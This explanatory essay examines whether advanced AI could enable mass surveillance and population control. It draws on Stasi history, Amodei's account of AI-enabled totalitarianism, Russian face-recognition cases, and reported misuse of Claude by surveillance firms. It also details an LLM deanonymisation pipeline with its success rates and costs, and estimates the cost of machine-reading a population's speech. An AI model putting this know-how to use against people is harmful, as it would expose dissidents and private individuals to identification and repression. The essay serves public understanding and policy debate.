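# Could advanced AI be used for mass surveillance and control of populations?

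## What mass control requires and who might attempt it

Mass surveillance is watching or recording most of a population, not only named suspects. Mass influence is one actor deliberately shaping the beliefs or attitudes of a large part of a population. Mass control is the ability to make most of a population comply. It takes surveillance, influence and force together, because knowing what people think is not enough to make them comply.

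States attempted all of this with paper files, radio and informers long before AI. AI is relevant because much of the work is intellectual: listening, comparing files, judging character, writing and persuading. Language models are AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise, converse and, with tools, carry out tasks. They already do a fair amount of this work. Human-level AI would do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, and superhuman AI would do most of it better than the best people.

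The fear is about unprincipled actors, meaning people, factions, companies or governments that would use such systems against a population regardless of the law or the people's consent. A dictator fits this description, and so does an elected government's security service once it stops obeying the courts. A company with a few hundred million users could also fit it.

### The chain of control

Between a camera on a pole and an obedient citizen lie several pieces of work, and somebody or something has to do each of them:

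1. Gather records of what people do, say and write.
2. Attach each record to a real person.
3. Interpret the records, so that a heap of messages becomes a view of what someone thinks or plans.
4. Choose whom to act against.
5. Shape beliefs, so that fewer people want to resist.
6. Enforce, by arrest, dismissal, exclusion or violence, against those who still refuse.

If any step between gathering information and enforcing rules is missing, the earlier steps are wasted. A recording that nobody listens to has no effect unless people believe that someone is listening. Shaping beliefs is somewhat different because it reduces the need for the other steps. A population that agrees with its rulers needs less surveillance and fewer police.

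The Moscow metro's Sfera system is a small working example of AI-assisted surveillance and control. It lets passengers pay their fare by face recognition, and is one of six deployed AI systems that *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces from conception to current use. Sfera's cameras capture faces, and links to passport and local administration databases identify them. By 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported arrests shortly before large holidays, ahead of any planned demonstration. The process uses attendance at past protests as a proxy for people's opinions, which it does not detect directly, and police officers still make the arrests.

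### Labour, the old constraint

For most of history, each of those steps needed many people. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, according to Jens Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* (1996), part of the Stasi archive's handbook on the ministry. That was one for every 176 inhabitants, based on the population of 16 million given in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, one for about every 90 citizens, according to *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS* (the ministry's German initials), from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv.

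The informer total is an estimate that the Stasi Records Agency (BStU) drew mainly from the ministry's own statistics for the end of 1988. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses lower figures for the 1980s, about 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers. On either count, staff and informers together made up between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent of the population.

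The informers' job was to listen for anything from a privately voiced opinion to organised political activity, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. Stasi officers chose them, generally turning volunteers away, and met them regularly in secret while the informers carried on as colleagues, neighbours and friends. Among the full-time staff in the 1980s, only 15 per cent were "political-operative" officers, the core of the secret police, according to Gieseke's breakdown. Another 22 per cent did guard and security duty, and nearly 7 per cent did typing and clerical writing.

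Punishment was laborious too. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open persecution. It refused people university places, blocked their promotions or ruined their reputations with partly true rumours. This work took more hours than an arrest, and some historians suspect that it helps explain why the Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. Gieseke treats this as a hypothesis and also points to the growing number of Western visitors, diplomats and journalists the Stasi wanted to watch.

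Then the ministry ran short of money and recruits. In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister, ordered that staffing should in principle not rise above its level at the end of February. He cited the strained economy, cuts in funds and the small birth cohorts then reaching working age. He also remarked that a large staff was itself a security risk. Staff growth fell from about four per cent a year to under two, but total numbers did not stop rising until 1987. Even a police state with priority access to the national budget was limited by how many people it could employ.

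Stasi informers also affected people they did not report on. Lichter and colleagues compared East German counties on either side of district borders, where separate Stasi offices had recruited informers at different rates. In counties where the density of informers had been higher, people surveyed in 2003 and 2008 trusted strangers less. The effect was modest but lasted more than a decade after the state ended. Trust was a tenth of a standard deviation lower for a rise in informer density of more than a third of the average. East Germans knew there were informers among them, and many kept their views to themselves without any officer having to intervene.

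Mass control has depended on people's obedience as well as their numbers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be. For example, an officer can refuse to shoot, or an informer can withhold information.

The Stasi's ideology also helps explain its failure, which neither the number of its officers nor their conscience fully accounts for. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) describes a ministry with enormous powers that neither predicted the revolution adequately nor suppressed it. The Stasi shared the ruling party's ideological biases and gave the party a distorted picture of society, which hardened the party's opposition to reform. Even during the revolution, the ministry believed that presenting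 party policy vigorously would end the discontent. Another 50,000 officers with the same outlook would probably have sent the party more distorted reports.

### What AI would add

The best AI systems of late 2026 already match or beat experts at some intellectual work. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The same month, OpenAI announced a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction (*Research acceleration*). However, Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

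Amodei describes a stronger system, which he calls "powerful AI." It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can use any tool available to a person working at a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

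This would ease the labour constraint. If one million copies, running at the bottom of Amodei's speed range, watched China's 1.4 billion people, they would do the work of ten million human readers, or one for every 140 inhabitants. That is more watchers per person than the Stasi had in full-time staff, in a country almost ninety times as large, even without counting the extra hours that software can run. The assumptions are also low, since Amodei speaks of millions of copies and the top of his speed range is ten times higher. A government would need its computers for other work too, but it could use a large share of them elsewhere and still match the Stasi's ratio, without needing typists or meetings with informers.

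AI would help with some stages of mass control more than others. Phones, payment systems and cameras already collect more data than any staff could look at, so human-level AI would add little to collection, while a superhuman system might break into computers that now keep their contents private. Matching records to people is detective work that would be easy to repeat once a machine could do it. Interpretation would change most, because AI could read every conversation closely. AI could also shape beliefs by giving each citizen a patient conversational partner, which no propaganda ministry could ever have enough staff to do.

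It is harder to judge how much AI would help a ruler choose whom to act against. Using AI to read more records would give the ruler more grounds for suspicion, but acting on suspicion still involves the calibration dilemma of either flagging too many innocent people or missing too many opponents. Better models would ease this dilemma only to the extent that the records show who the opponents are.

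Enforcement gains least from software alone. In Gieseke's breakdown, guard duty and military-operational service together took 27 per cent of the Stasi's posts, and a language model without a body can fill none of those. That figure excludes the ordinary police, the prisons and the army. A regime can enforce some things with software, by closing a bank account or refusing a train ticket, but for the rest it needs people who obey or machines that can use force.

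### Amodei's four tools and his ranking of actors

Amodei's essay is the most prominent recent account of how AI tools might combine to control a population. He lists four. The first is fully autonomous weapons, millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen around. The second is AI surveillance, which would read and make sense of the world's electronic communications and could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never voiced their disagreement. The third is AI propaganda, in which a personal agent would learn about someone over years and gradually shape their opinions. The fourth is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that would plan the use of the other three.

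Amodei's list covers nearly the whole chain. Surveillance covers everything from gathering to choosing, propaganda covers belief, and drones supply the force that software lacks. But the evidence for each item is much thinner than the description. For drones, he cites the war in Ukraine, though he notes that the weapons there are not yet fully autonomous. For propaganda, he cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", in which users became delusional while talking to a chatbot or grew attached to one. These cases show that a chatbot can strongly influence some people, but not that anyone can steer most people towards a chosen ideology. Amodei says he does not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

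He ranks those who might attempt this by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state, and he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. Democracies competitive in AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but those safeguards partly depend on such abuses needing many people's cooperation, and AI tools need very few people to operate them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person, or a handful, could operate a drone army without anyone else's consent. Other non-democratic states with large data centres come third. They could seize the machines and run someone else's models on them, though they could not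 build better ones. AI companies come last. They have the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because AI might find nuclear-armed submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to retaliate. Others expect defences to improve along with attacks. He answers that such defences would need comparably powerful AI, and that whoever leads may pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. Even if several powers held each other in check, he adds, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

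Amodei has a stake in this ranking, and he admits that it is "somewhat awkward" to rank AI companies as the head of one. He also concludes from it that nobody should sell advanced chips to China, a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that when the essay came out, Anthropic had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude ran in classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose products the US immigration service uses to track down migrants. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hurt open models, and David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge of fearmongering. Amodei rejects these accusations, which concern his motives and the size of the danger but don't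 settle which steps of the chain would work.

Sania and colleagues pose a more substantial challenge to the ranking. They studied six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found features that enable authoritarian practice under every kind of government: merged databases, gaps in the law, and human checks that users skip. They conclude that the type of regime does not by itself determine whether a system enables authoritarian practice, and that such practice does not require highly capable models. For example, the police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs en masse, collects data with advanced computer vision but uses simple rules to determine who is detained.

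That last point is a strong reason not to assume that the danger will arrive only with superhuman AI. The case against the ranking is weaker, because the study covered features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so its findings can't be used to compare regimes. Its cases suggest that regimes differ. Amsterdam scrapped its welfare fraud detection system after audits found bias, while Russia's biometric data law exempts the intelligence services and the police.

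### Two views of what AI changes

On one view, AI removes the historical limits on control. Rule by secret police required many people, who were a security risk and sometimes refused orders. Software that can read, judge, persuade and eventually fly drones would remove all of these limits together. The eventual result would be stable totalitarianism, a regime that lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside it can remove it. Amodei leans toward this view, at least for countries where no rival power has comparable AI.

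The opposing view is that AI only changes which limits a ruler faces. A ruler who no longer needs 189,000 informers still needs chips, electricity, data centres and engineers to run them. Those engineers are fewer than the informers were, and probably harder to replace. Labour was also never the only limit. The Stasi misread 1989 despite having informers all over the country, because it saw what the party already believed. A model could make the same mistake much faster if its owners train it on the party's account of the country, or correct it whenever it reports something unwelcome.

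If AI removes the limits, errors, refusals and blind spots should shrink at every step of the chain as models improve, whereas if it only moves the limits, some should remain however capable the models become. The answer may well differ between steps. Reading a billion messages mostly takes labour, but more labour may not help at all in knowing which senders will be protesting in the street next month.

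## Gathering records and attaching them to real people

The first two steps in the chain of control are gathering records and attaching them to people. The Stasi did both at once, because an informer who reported a conversation usually knew who had been talking. Phones, cameras and websites now produce far more records, mostly for commercial or administrative reasons, and many carry no name. A government that wants to use these records against its population has to obtain them and then work out whom each one describes.

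### Where the records come from

China has nearly one surveillance camera for every two people, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*, which relies on estimates by Comparitech, a website that reviews security and privacy products. That would be about 700 million cameras. Global Voices doesn't explain how Comparitech counted them, and the total is a poor guide to what the police can watch. If a shop camera stores its footage only on a disc in the shop, for example, the police can't use it until an officer collects it.

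In 2023, Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices connected to one centre that stores and processes their data, according to journalist Andrei Zakharov's book *Russian Cyberpunk*, cited by Global Voices. That is roughly one device for every 60 residents, a far lower ratio than China's, but the figure is more informative because all of these devices feed the same system. Zakharov also writes that the city has collected comprehensive data on Muscovites since 2014 and uses AI to combine different agencies' files.

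Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, then searches a database of named photographs for the one with the most similar numbers. It can do this live. According to Interia's Polish news report *Rosja wykorzystuje system rozpoznawania twarzy do aresztowań Ukraińców*, the Russian system compares camera images with lists of people the authorities want to arrest or watch, and alerts the police when it finds a likely match. The same software can search stored footage, so police who learn a name today can look up where that person went last month.

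Number-plate readers photograph each passing car, convert the plate to text and store it with the time and place. The plate can then be matched to the car's owner in the vehicle register, so no image of a face is needed. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes that police in Massachusetts track all drivers this way without a warrant, and that federal agencies often benefit from what state and local police collect. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, which is campaigning for laws against the practice, and doesn't say how many readers there are. People in more than one political camp worry about plate readers. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that Flock, a large supplier of the readers,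 has built a system that can track dissenters.

Phones give a more continuous record than either kind of camera. The network needs a phone's approximate location to connect a call, and many apps collect a more exact one. Epstein writes that precise location data makes it easy for US police and federal agents to track people who attend protests or watch immigration officers at work.

A government can order a phone company to hand over people's locations, or it can buy them from a data broker. Apps, often free ones, collect their users' locations for advertising. Brokers buy these records, combine them with records from other apps and shops, and sell the result. An agency that buys the data doesn't have to coerce a company, and it may not need the warrant that US courts require for tracking someone's phone over a long period. The phone's owner never learns of the purchase. Brokers also sell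 to private customers, so a company or political faction with enough money could assemble files that once required a secret police force.

Passport offices, tax authorities, vehicle registers and benefit agencies hold people's names and registered addresses, and firms such as Palantir and Babel Street sell software that combines these records with commercial and public data. Palantir's ELITE app, made for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, maps people whom the agency might deport. It opens a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address, according to 404 Media, which Epstein quotes. The app gives a score because records conflict. One may list an old flat and another a sister's house, so the software has to estimate which is right.

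### Why a few facts identify most people

Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person. This is easy when both records contain a passport number. When they don't, the software compares the facts they share and estimates how unlikely it is that two different people would have all of them in common.

A few facts are usually enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87 per cent of the US population, though none of the three is secret and none would identify anyone alone. Over an 80-year span there are 365 × 80 × 2, or 58,400, combinations of birth date and sex. In a postal district of 10,000 people with birth dates spread evenly, about 84 per cent of residents would therefore have a combination no one else in the district shares.

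A yes-or-no fact that is true of half the population halves the number of people a record could describe. Thirty-one such facts, if they were independent of each other, would be enough to tell apart everyone in China, because they have more than two billion possible combinations. Real facts overlap (most people who work at a hospital in Lyon also live near Lyon), so more of them are needed, but rare facts make up for this by excluding nearly everyone at once.

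In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked some of the anonymous records in a set of film ratings published by Netflix to public profiles on the film website IMDb. A few films were enough to make a link. They gave more weight to obscure films, because popular ones do little to distinguish one person from another. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

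De Montjoye's four points pick out one trail among many, but someone still has to work out whose it is. This is seldom hard with location data, because a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, and an address register can link that home to a name. Identifying people from ordinary writing was much harder. Someone who complains on a forum about a landlord, a thesis supervisor and a sick dog may have revealed plenty, but not in columns that a program could compare. Until recently, piecing those details together took a human investigator, so it happened only to people considered worth an investigator's time.

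### Language models as investigators

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do an investigator's work of deanonymisation, which means finding the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record. Researchers can only check the answers if they already know the real identities, so the team began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had posted and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but left in details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify each person.

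It correctly identified 226 of the 338, a recall of 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent. Each profile cost between one and four dollars. On two smaller sets of Reddit users the agent did worse, with recall of 25 to 52 per cent and precision of 72 to 90 per cent.

If the Hacker News rates held for a million accounts, a government would pay one to four million dollars for about 670,000 correct names and 74,000 wrong ones. Unlike an honest government, an unprincipled one might tolerate wrongly accusing that many people, particularly if it only wanted a list of people to question.

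The researchers also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of the scientists had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of the 33. The team checked by hand and judged nine names right and two wrong, though nobody could fully verify this. Nine people is a small sample, and scientists who describe their published work are unusually easy to look up, but redacting the transcripts hadn't been enough to keep these people anonymous.

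An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because much of its success may be due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches people between two fixed collections. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses everything a user has posted into a short biography, with the facts that might help to identify someone.
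2. **Search.** Software converts each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar lists, and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the candidates on this shortlist with the profile and picks one or none. A more capable model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The model gives each match a confidence score. The attacker sets a threshold and throws away every match below it, which costs recall but raises precision.

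For comparison, the team adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method to professional facts such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows the share of the 987 people whom each method found when the threshold allowed one wrong answer in ten, and when it allowed one in a hundred.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
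| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps, with the most reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at high precision comes from the third step, in which a model compares the candidates in detail. Search usually gets the right person onto the shortlist but often fails to rank that person first. The model can rule out a candidate who, for example, changed jobs in the wrong year. The researchers say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and that the change is in the cost.

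In two further tests, the system had to match two halves of the same Reddit user's history. It matched about a third of users at 99 per cent precision when the halves were a year apart, and 2.8 per cent when it had only their opinions of films to go on. In the film test, users who wrote more were easier to match. At 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

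### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test subjects were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and will have written more freely than a dissident would. They accept that recall may be lower in real use, but argue that precision should hold up because a well-calibrated system should decline to guess when the writer has been careful.

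That argument is sound only if the right person is somewhere in the collection. In the main tests the right person always was. The paper gives a formula for what happens otherwise:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the collection. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of the remaining accounts, which have no correct match, that the system matches to someone anyway. When π is small, nearly all accounts have no correct match, so even a tiny F can produce more wrong matches than correct ones.

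The researchers estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find 9 per cent of the findable people at 90 per cent precision. This is the least well-supported estimate in the paper. By the formula, F would have to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 accounts with no match, far too few to measure a rate that low. If F were actually one in 5,000, the test could easily have produced no errors, and precision would be about 4 per cent.

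This is a serious obstacle for a stalker or a company with a partial customer list. It matters much less to a state, which has a file on nearly every resident and can be fairly sure that the person behind a domestic account is in its records. The state's problem is the number of candidates it has to search. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 27 per cent with 100 million candidates, but that extrapolation spans three orders of magnitude in which nobody has run a test.

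A state also needs the technique less than the paper's warnings about dissidents might suggest. If it can order a website to hand over the phone number behind an account, and shops must record a passport for every SIM card, it can identify the account's owner without a language model. Deanonymisation by language model is more useful against people who write on foreign platforms that the state can't compel to hand over data. It is also useful to anyone who lacks a state's legal powers, including a police unit acting without its courts' knowledge.

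Stronger models would probably raise these numbers. In the film test, more reasoning effort by the same model doubled recall at 99 per cent precision, from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. The price of a profile should also fall. A superhuman system might combine hundreds of clues that each mean almost nothing to a human investigator. It would still need the same person to have left overlapping clues in two places, and one film in common is very little evidence for any system to use.

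### Footage and political offenders in Russia

Russia has the clearest record of police using cameras against political offenders. Global Voices traces the practice to the protests of 2021 and the prosecutions known as the "Palace Case". Police came to Yevgeny Yesenov's flat the day after a rally. A court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony, and he served about a year and a half before being paroled. The Sfera system in the Moscow metro was identifying protesters in the same period. Global Voices reports that after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police also used footage to find people who wrote anti-war graffiti or set fire to army enlistment offices.

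Yuri Strubalin, a pensioner in Astrakhan, was one of the graffiti writers. He wrote pacifist messages in marker on the walls of several historic buildings. Police found him through CCTV and opened a case for vandalism motivated by political hatred, according to Caucasian Knot's *Pensioner from Astrakhan sentenced for pacifist statements* (2024), and he received three years of restricted freedom. Before there were street cameras, police would have had to go door to door to find him, and few forces would probably have done that for such a minor target.

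Another widely told case is weaker evidence. Global Voices reports that a 15-year-old from the Stavropol region received 70 hours of compulsory labour in June 2026 for writing "Navalny", after the dead opposition leader, on a bus stop that February. This appears to be an older case with the wrong year. OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, reported in October 2025 that a 14-year-old from Stavropol had received 70 hours of community service for the same act, after police detained her on 16 February 2025, the first anniversary of Navalny's death. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian schoolgirl sentenced to community service for Navalny bus stop graffiti* (2025) gives the same dates. Neither of the 2025 reports mentions cameras. Global Voices writes that anti-extremism police officers were monitoring the district, so someone may have seen the girl in person.

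On the morning of 10 May 2026, a 20-year-old woman in Yekaterinburg drew a swastika in black marker on a poster of Vladimir Putin, and cameras recorded it, according to Kommersant's *Суд на Урале арестовал девушку за свастику на плакате с Владимиром Путиным*. She told the court that it was a joke and got 12 days' detention for displaying a Nazi symbol. Kommersant doesn't report how the police identified her from the footage. They may have used face recognition, or a detective may have asked around, and the same uncertainty applies to Strubalin's case. Cameras plainly help Russian police to punish small acts of dissent, but the published accounts mostly don't establish how much of that is due to AI.

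Face recognition also makes mistakes. At a railway station in St Petersburg, police ran after a musician named Dmitry Galaminsky and stopped him because a face recognition system had mistaken him for Dmytro Gordon, a Ukrainian journalist whom a Russian military court had sentenced in his absence to 14 years. By the musician's account, reported by Interia, officers checked his papers, and one felt his face and hair for make-up or a wig before they let him go. A better model would make fewer such errors, but each one takes up several officers' time, and a system that scans millions of faces a day can make many.

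### What a better model could not supply

AI can't analyse records that don't exist. Two people who leave their phones at home and talk on a walk create no records to link, except footage from any cameras they pass. Few people are this careful, and a single lapse can expose them. A government can also make unrecorded activity harder without AI, by abolishing cash, requiring a passport for every SIM card or putting a camera in each stairwell. These measures depend on money and political power. AI adds little to them, except that rulers have more reason to pay for new sensors once a machine can interpret what they record.

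Encryption protects records that do exist. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can turn a message back into readable text, so an AI's skill at reading doesn't help it with the scrambled version. The service that carries the message may still know who wrote to whom and when, which is often enough to map a group of friends. A superhuman system might discover a flaw in the encryption. More plausibly, it would break into the phones themselves, where the messages are stored in readable form. If it could easily do that to millions of phones at once, encryption would offer little protection. Police today can seize phones, as they did in Stavropol, where they searched the girl's home and her parents' home and took her phone over one word at a bus stop. This works, but each phone takes a team of officers, so labour still limits how many they can seize.

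The last limit is that whoever holds the data may refuse to share it. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites cap the rate at which outsiders can collect posts and restrict bulk exports, so that anyone trying to identify users has less to search. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a privacy bill that its supporters hope will keep personal data from the federal government, and in February 2026 the state's House was considering a similar one. A more capable model doesn't make a company or a state legislature more willing to share data, although it might break into their computers. Refusal works best where a court will back it, and a dictator can send police to seize the data. Even in a democracy, refusal protects people only if everyone who holds the same facts refuses. A phone company that goes to court to fight an order for its customers' location data achieves little if a weather app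 on the same phones is selling that data.

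## Reading and interpreting what a whole population says

A government that has a record of a conversation and knows who took part still has to work out what they meant. For decades, machines could store speech and text but not interpret them, so how much an agency could interpret depended on how many people it could pay to listen and read.

*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected more data than the government could analyse in real time. Ball covered this mass collection for the *Guardian* after Edward Snowden revealed it. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, wanted to "collect it all," but when the NSA had to justify the programme to Congress, the only result it could show for billions of dollars was finding one donation of $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. Unread data may explain only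 part of that failure. People who fund terrorists are rare, so even an agency that understood every call perfectly might not have found many more.

### From keywords to meaning

The old way to search stored messages was by keyword. Software compares each message with a list of words and passes on those that match. This is fast and inexpensive to run, but it flags harmless messages and misses suspicious ones. A search for "bomb" flags a message saying that a film bombed, but misses one in which plotters call their bomb a cake. Chinese internet users have written "35 May" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, to get past software that blocks the real date. Censors can add the new phrase to their list only after someone notices it.

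A language model can use the rest of a conversation to interpret each sentence. If someone writes "great speech from the minister, I nearly stayed awake," a program that counts positive words would classify this as praise, while a model trained on huge amounts of human writing will usually identify the sarcasm. A model can also keep track of relationships between people. If a woman writes that her son won't be home for the holidays, "same as Anna's boy," a model that has read her earlier messages may be able to infer that both young men have left the country to avoid the army.

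The model can then turn what it has read into records that officials can sort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account, apparently working for a commercial surveillance firm called S2T, that gave Anthropic's model Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. The account asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. The firm's scheme had six groups, including "clerical," "military" and "diaspora." With these records, an official could list the government's opponents in one city without reading the posts. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, when the system was still a pilot. It doesn't report how often the labels were right.

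Stronger models would understand more hints and allusions, but they couldn't recover meaning that isn't in the text. If two friends agree on a code word face to face, a better model might notice that their talk of cake makes no sense, but it couldn't tell from the messages alone what they were planning. People who know that a machine reads everything may also stop writing what they think.

### What it would cost to read everything

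Suppose a government wanted a language model to read everything that 100 million people say aloud. Matthias Mehl and colleagues, who had nearly 400 university students in the United States and Mexico wear small recorders, reported in 2007 that they spoke about 16,000 words a day on average. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For a small model, ten cents per million tokens of input is a reasonable price to assume, since Google charged that for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. The sum is then:

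- 100 million people × 16,000 words = 1.6 trillion words a day
- 1.6 trillion words ÷ 0.75 = 2.13 trillion tokens a day
- 2.13 million lots of a million tokens × $0.10 = $213,000 a day, or about $78 million a year

A better model at one dollar per million tokens would cost about $780 million a year. Human readers could not do this work. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person reads 120,000 words, so the government would need about 13 million people reading every day of the year. That is one reader for every seven or eight inhabitants, whereas the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176. Even at $10,000 a year each, the readers would cost $133 billion.

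The $78 million covers a single reading of finished text. Some of the costs it leaves out are small. A day's text for 100 million people would take up about 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Writing a 100-word note on every person every day would add about $2 million a year at Flash-Lite's output price of 40 cents per million tokens.

A model can catch an allusion to something a person said three weeks ago only if it has the earlier conversation, and processing that context costs more. Rereading everyone's past month each day would cost about thirty times as much, or roughly $2.4 billion a year. Using summaries instead would cost far less, but they might leave out the details needed to understand the allusion.

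Transcription could cost even more. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words a day take about 107 minutes to say, and OpenAI launched its Whisper transcription service in 2023 at 0.6 cents a minute. At that price, transcribing the speech of 100 million people would cost about $23 billion a year, 300 times the cost of reading the transcripts. A government that ran its own software would pay much less, but it might well still spend more on transcription than on interpreting the text.

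The most important omission is how the speech would be recorded, because cheaper models don't solve that problem. People say most of those 16,000 words in kitchens, cars and corridors where nothing is recording. Amodei imagines a government recording all public conversations, including those on street corners, which he thinks the US constitution would probably allow. AI could then transcribe the conversations and combine them into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. The government would still have to install microphones in public places, and it would hear nothing that people said at home unless it could also listen through their phones.

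The computing bill also excludes the effects of the model's errors, which waste the time of officers who follow up its reports and can harm the people it wrongly describes.

Written messages are much easier to process than speech because they are already text and most people write far fewer words than they speak. A state that could obtain every message could therefore probably read them all for less than $78 million a year. Ball argues that only policy and budgets now determine whether surveillance becomes all-pervasive. These estimates support his claim for writing that the state can obtain, but support it much less for speech.

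### Evidence of actual use

Intelligence agencies reveal little about what they do with language models. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, pieces together an account from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, with a focus on Britain. It concludes that agencies "appear" to be using AI to collect and interpret huge amounts of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" judge the mood of what people write, work out who is connected to whom, predict where people will go and pick out targets.

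Those hedges are necessary because much of the firmer evidence is about funding and computing infrastructure. In 2025 the British government gave a fund that invests in security technology another £330 million over four years. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would host data for British intelligence agencies. Both facts are consistent with an effort to process far more data, but neither shows whose messages a model analyses. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that their agencies used AI for tasks such as summarising and finding key information in a mass of data, but they didn't say whose data it was.

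New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, has examined how the country's two intelligence agencies use AI. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) reports that neither agency lets AI make decisions or relies on AI outputs to make them. They use it to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or unstructured data for human analysts. Horsley found this reassuring and judged the agencies cautious overall. But analysts may never look at the data the software ranks lowest. His public summary leaves out technical capabilities and operations, so it doesn't show how much data the software sorts or whom the data is about.

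AI companies have published more detail, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's most far-reaching case is in Mali, where a single consultant used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Officials can enter any phone number, and a language model writes a dossier on its user. The software doesn't require a court order. Claude did the engineering but didn't analyse anyone's communications. The platform uses other models for that, which run on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

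Lakana 360 collects data from the whole population, but according to Anthropic, a model writes a dossier only when an official asks for one. This takes much less computation than having a model read everything, and it suits a service that already knows whom it wants to look up. The platform relies on narrower signals to flag people whom nobody suspects. For example, it can recognise a voice across different SIM cards and infer that people are meeting secretly. Anthropic doesn't report how many dossiers the service has produced or how accurate they are.

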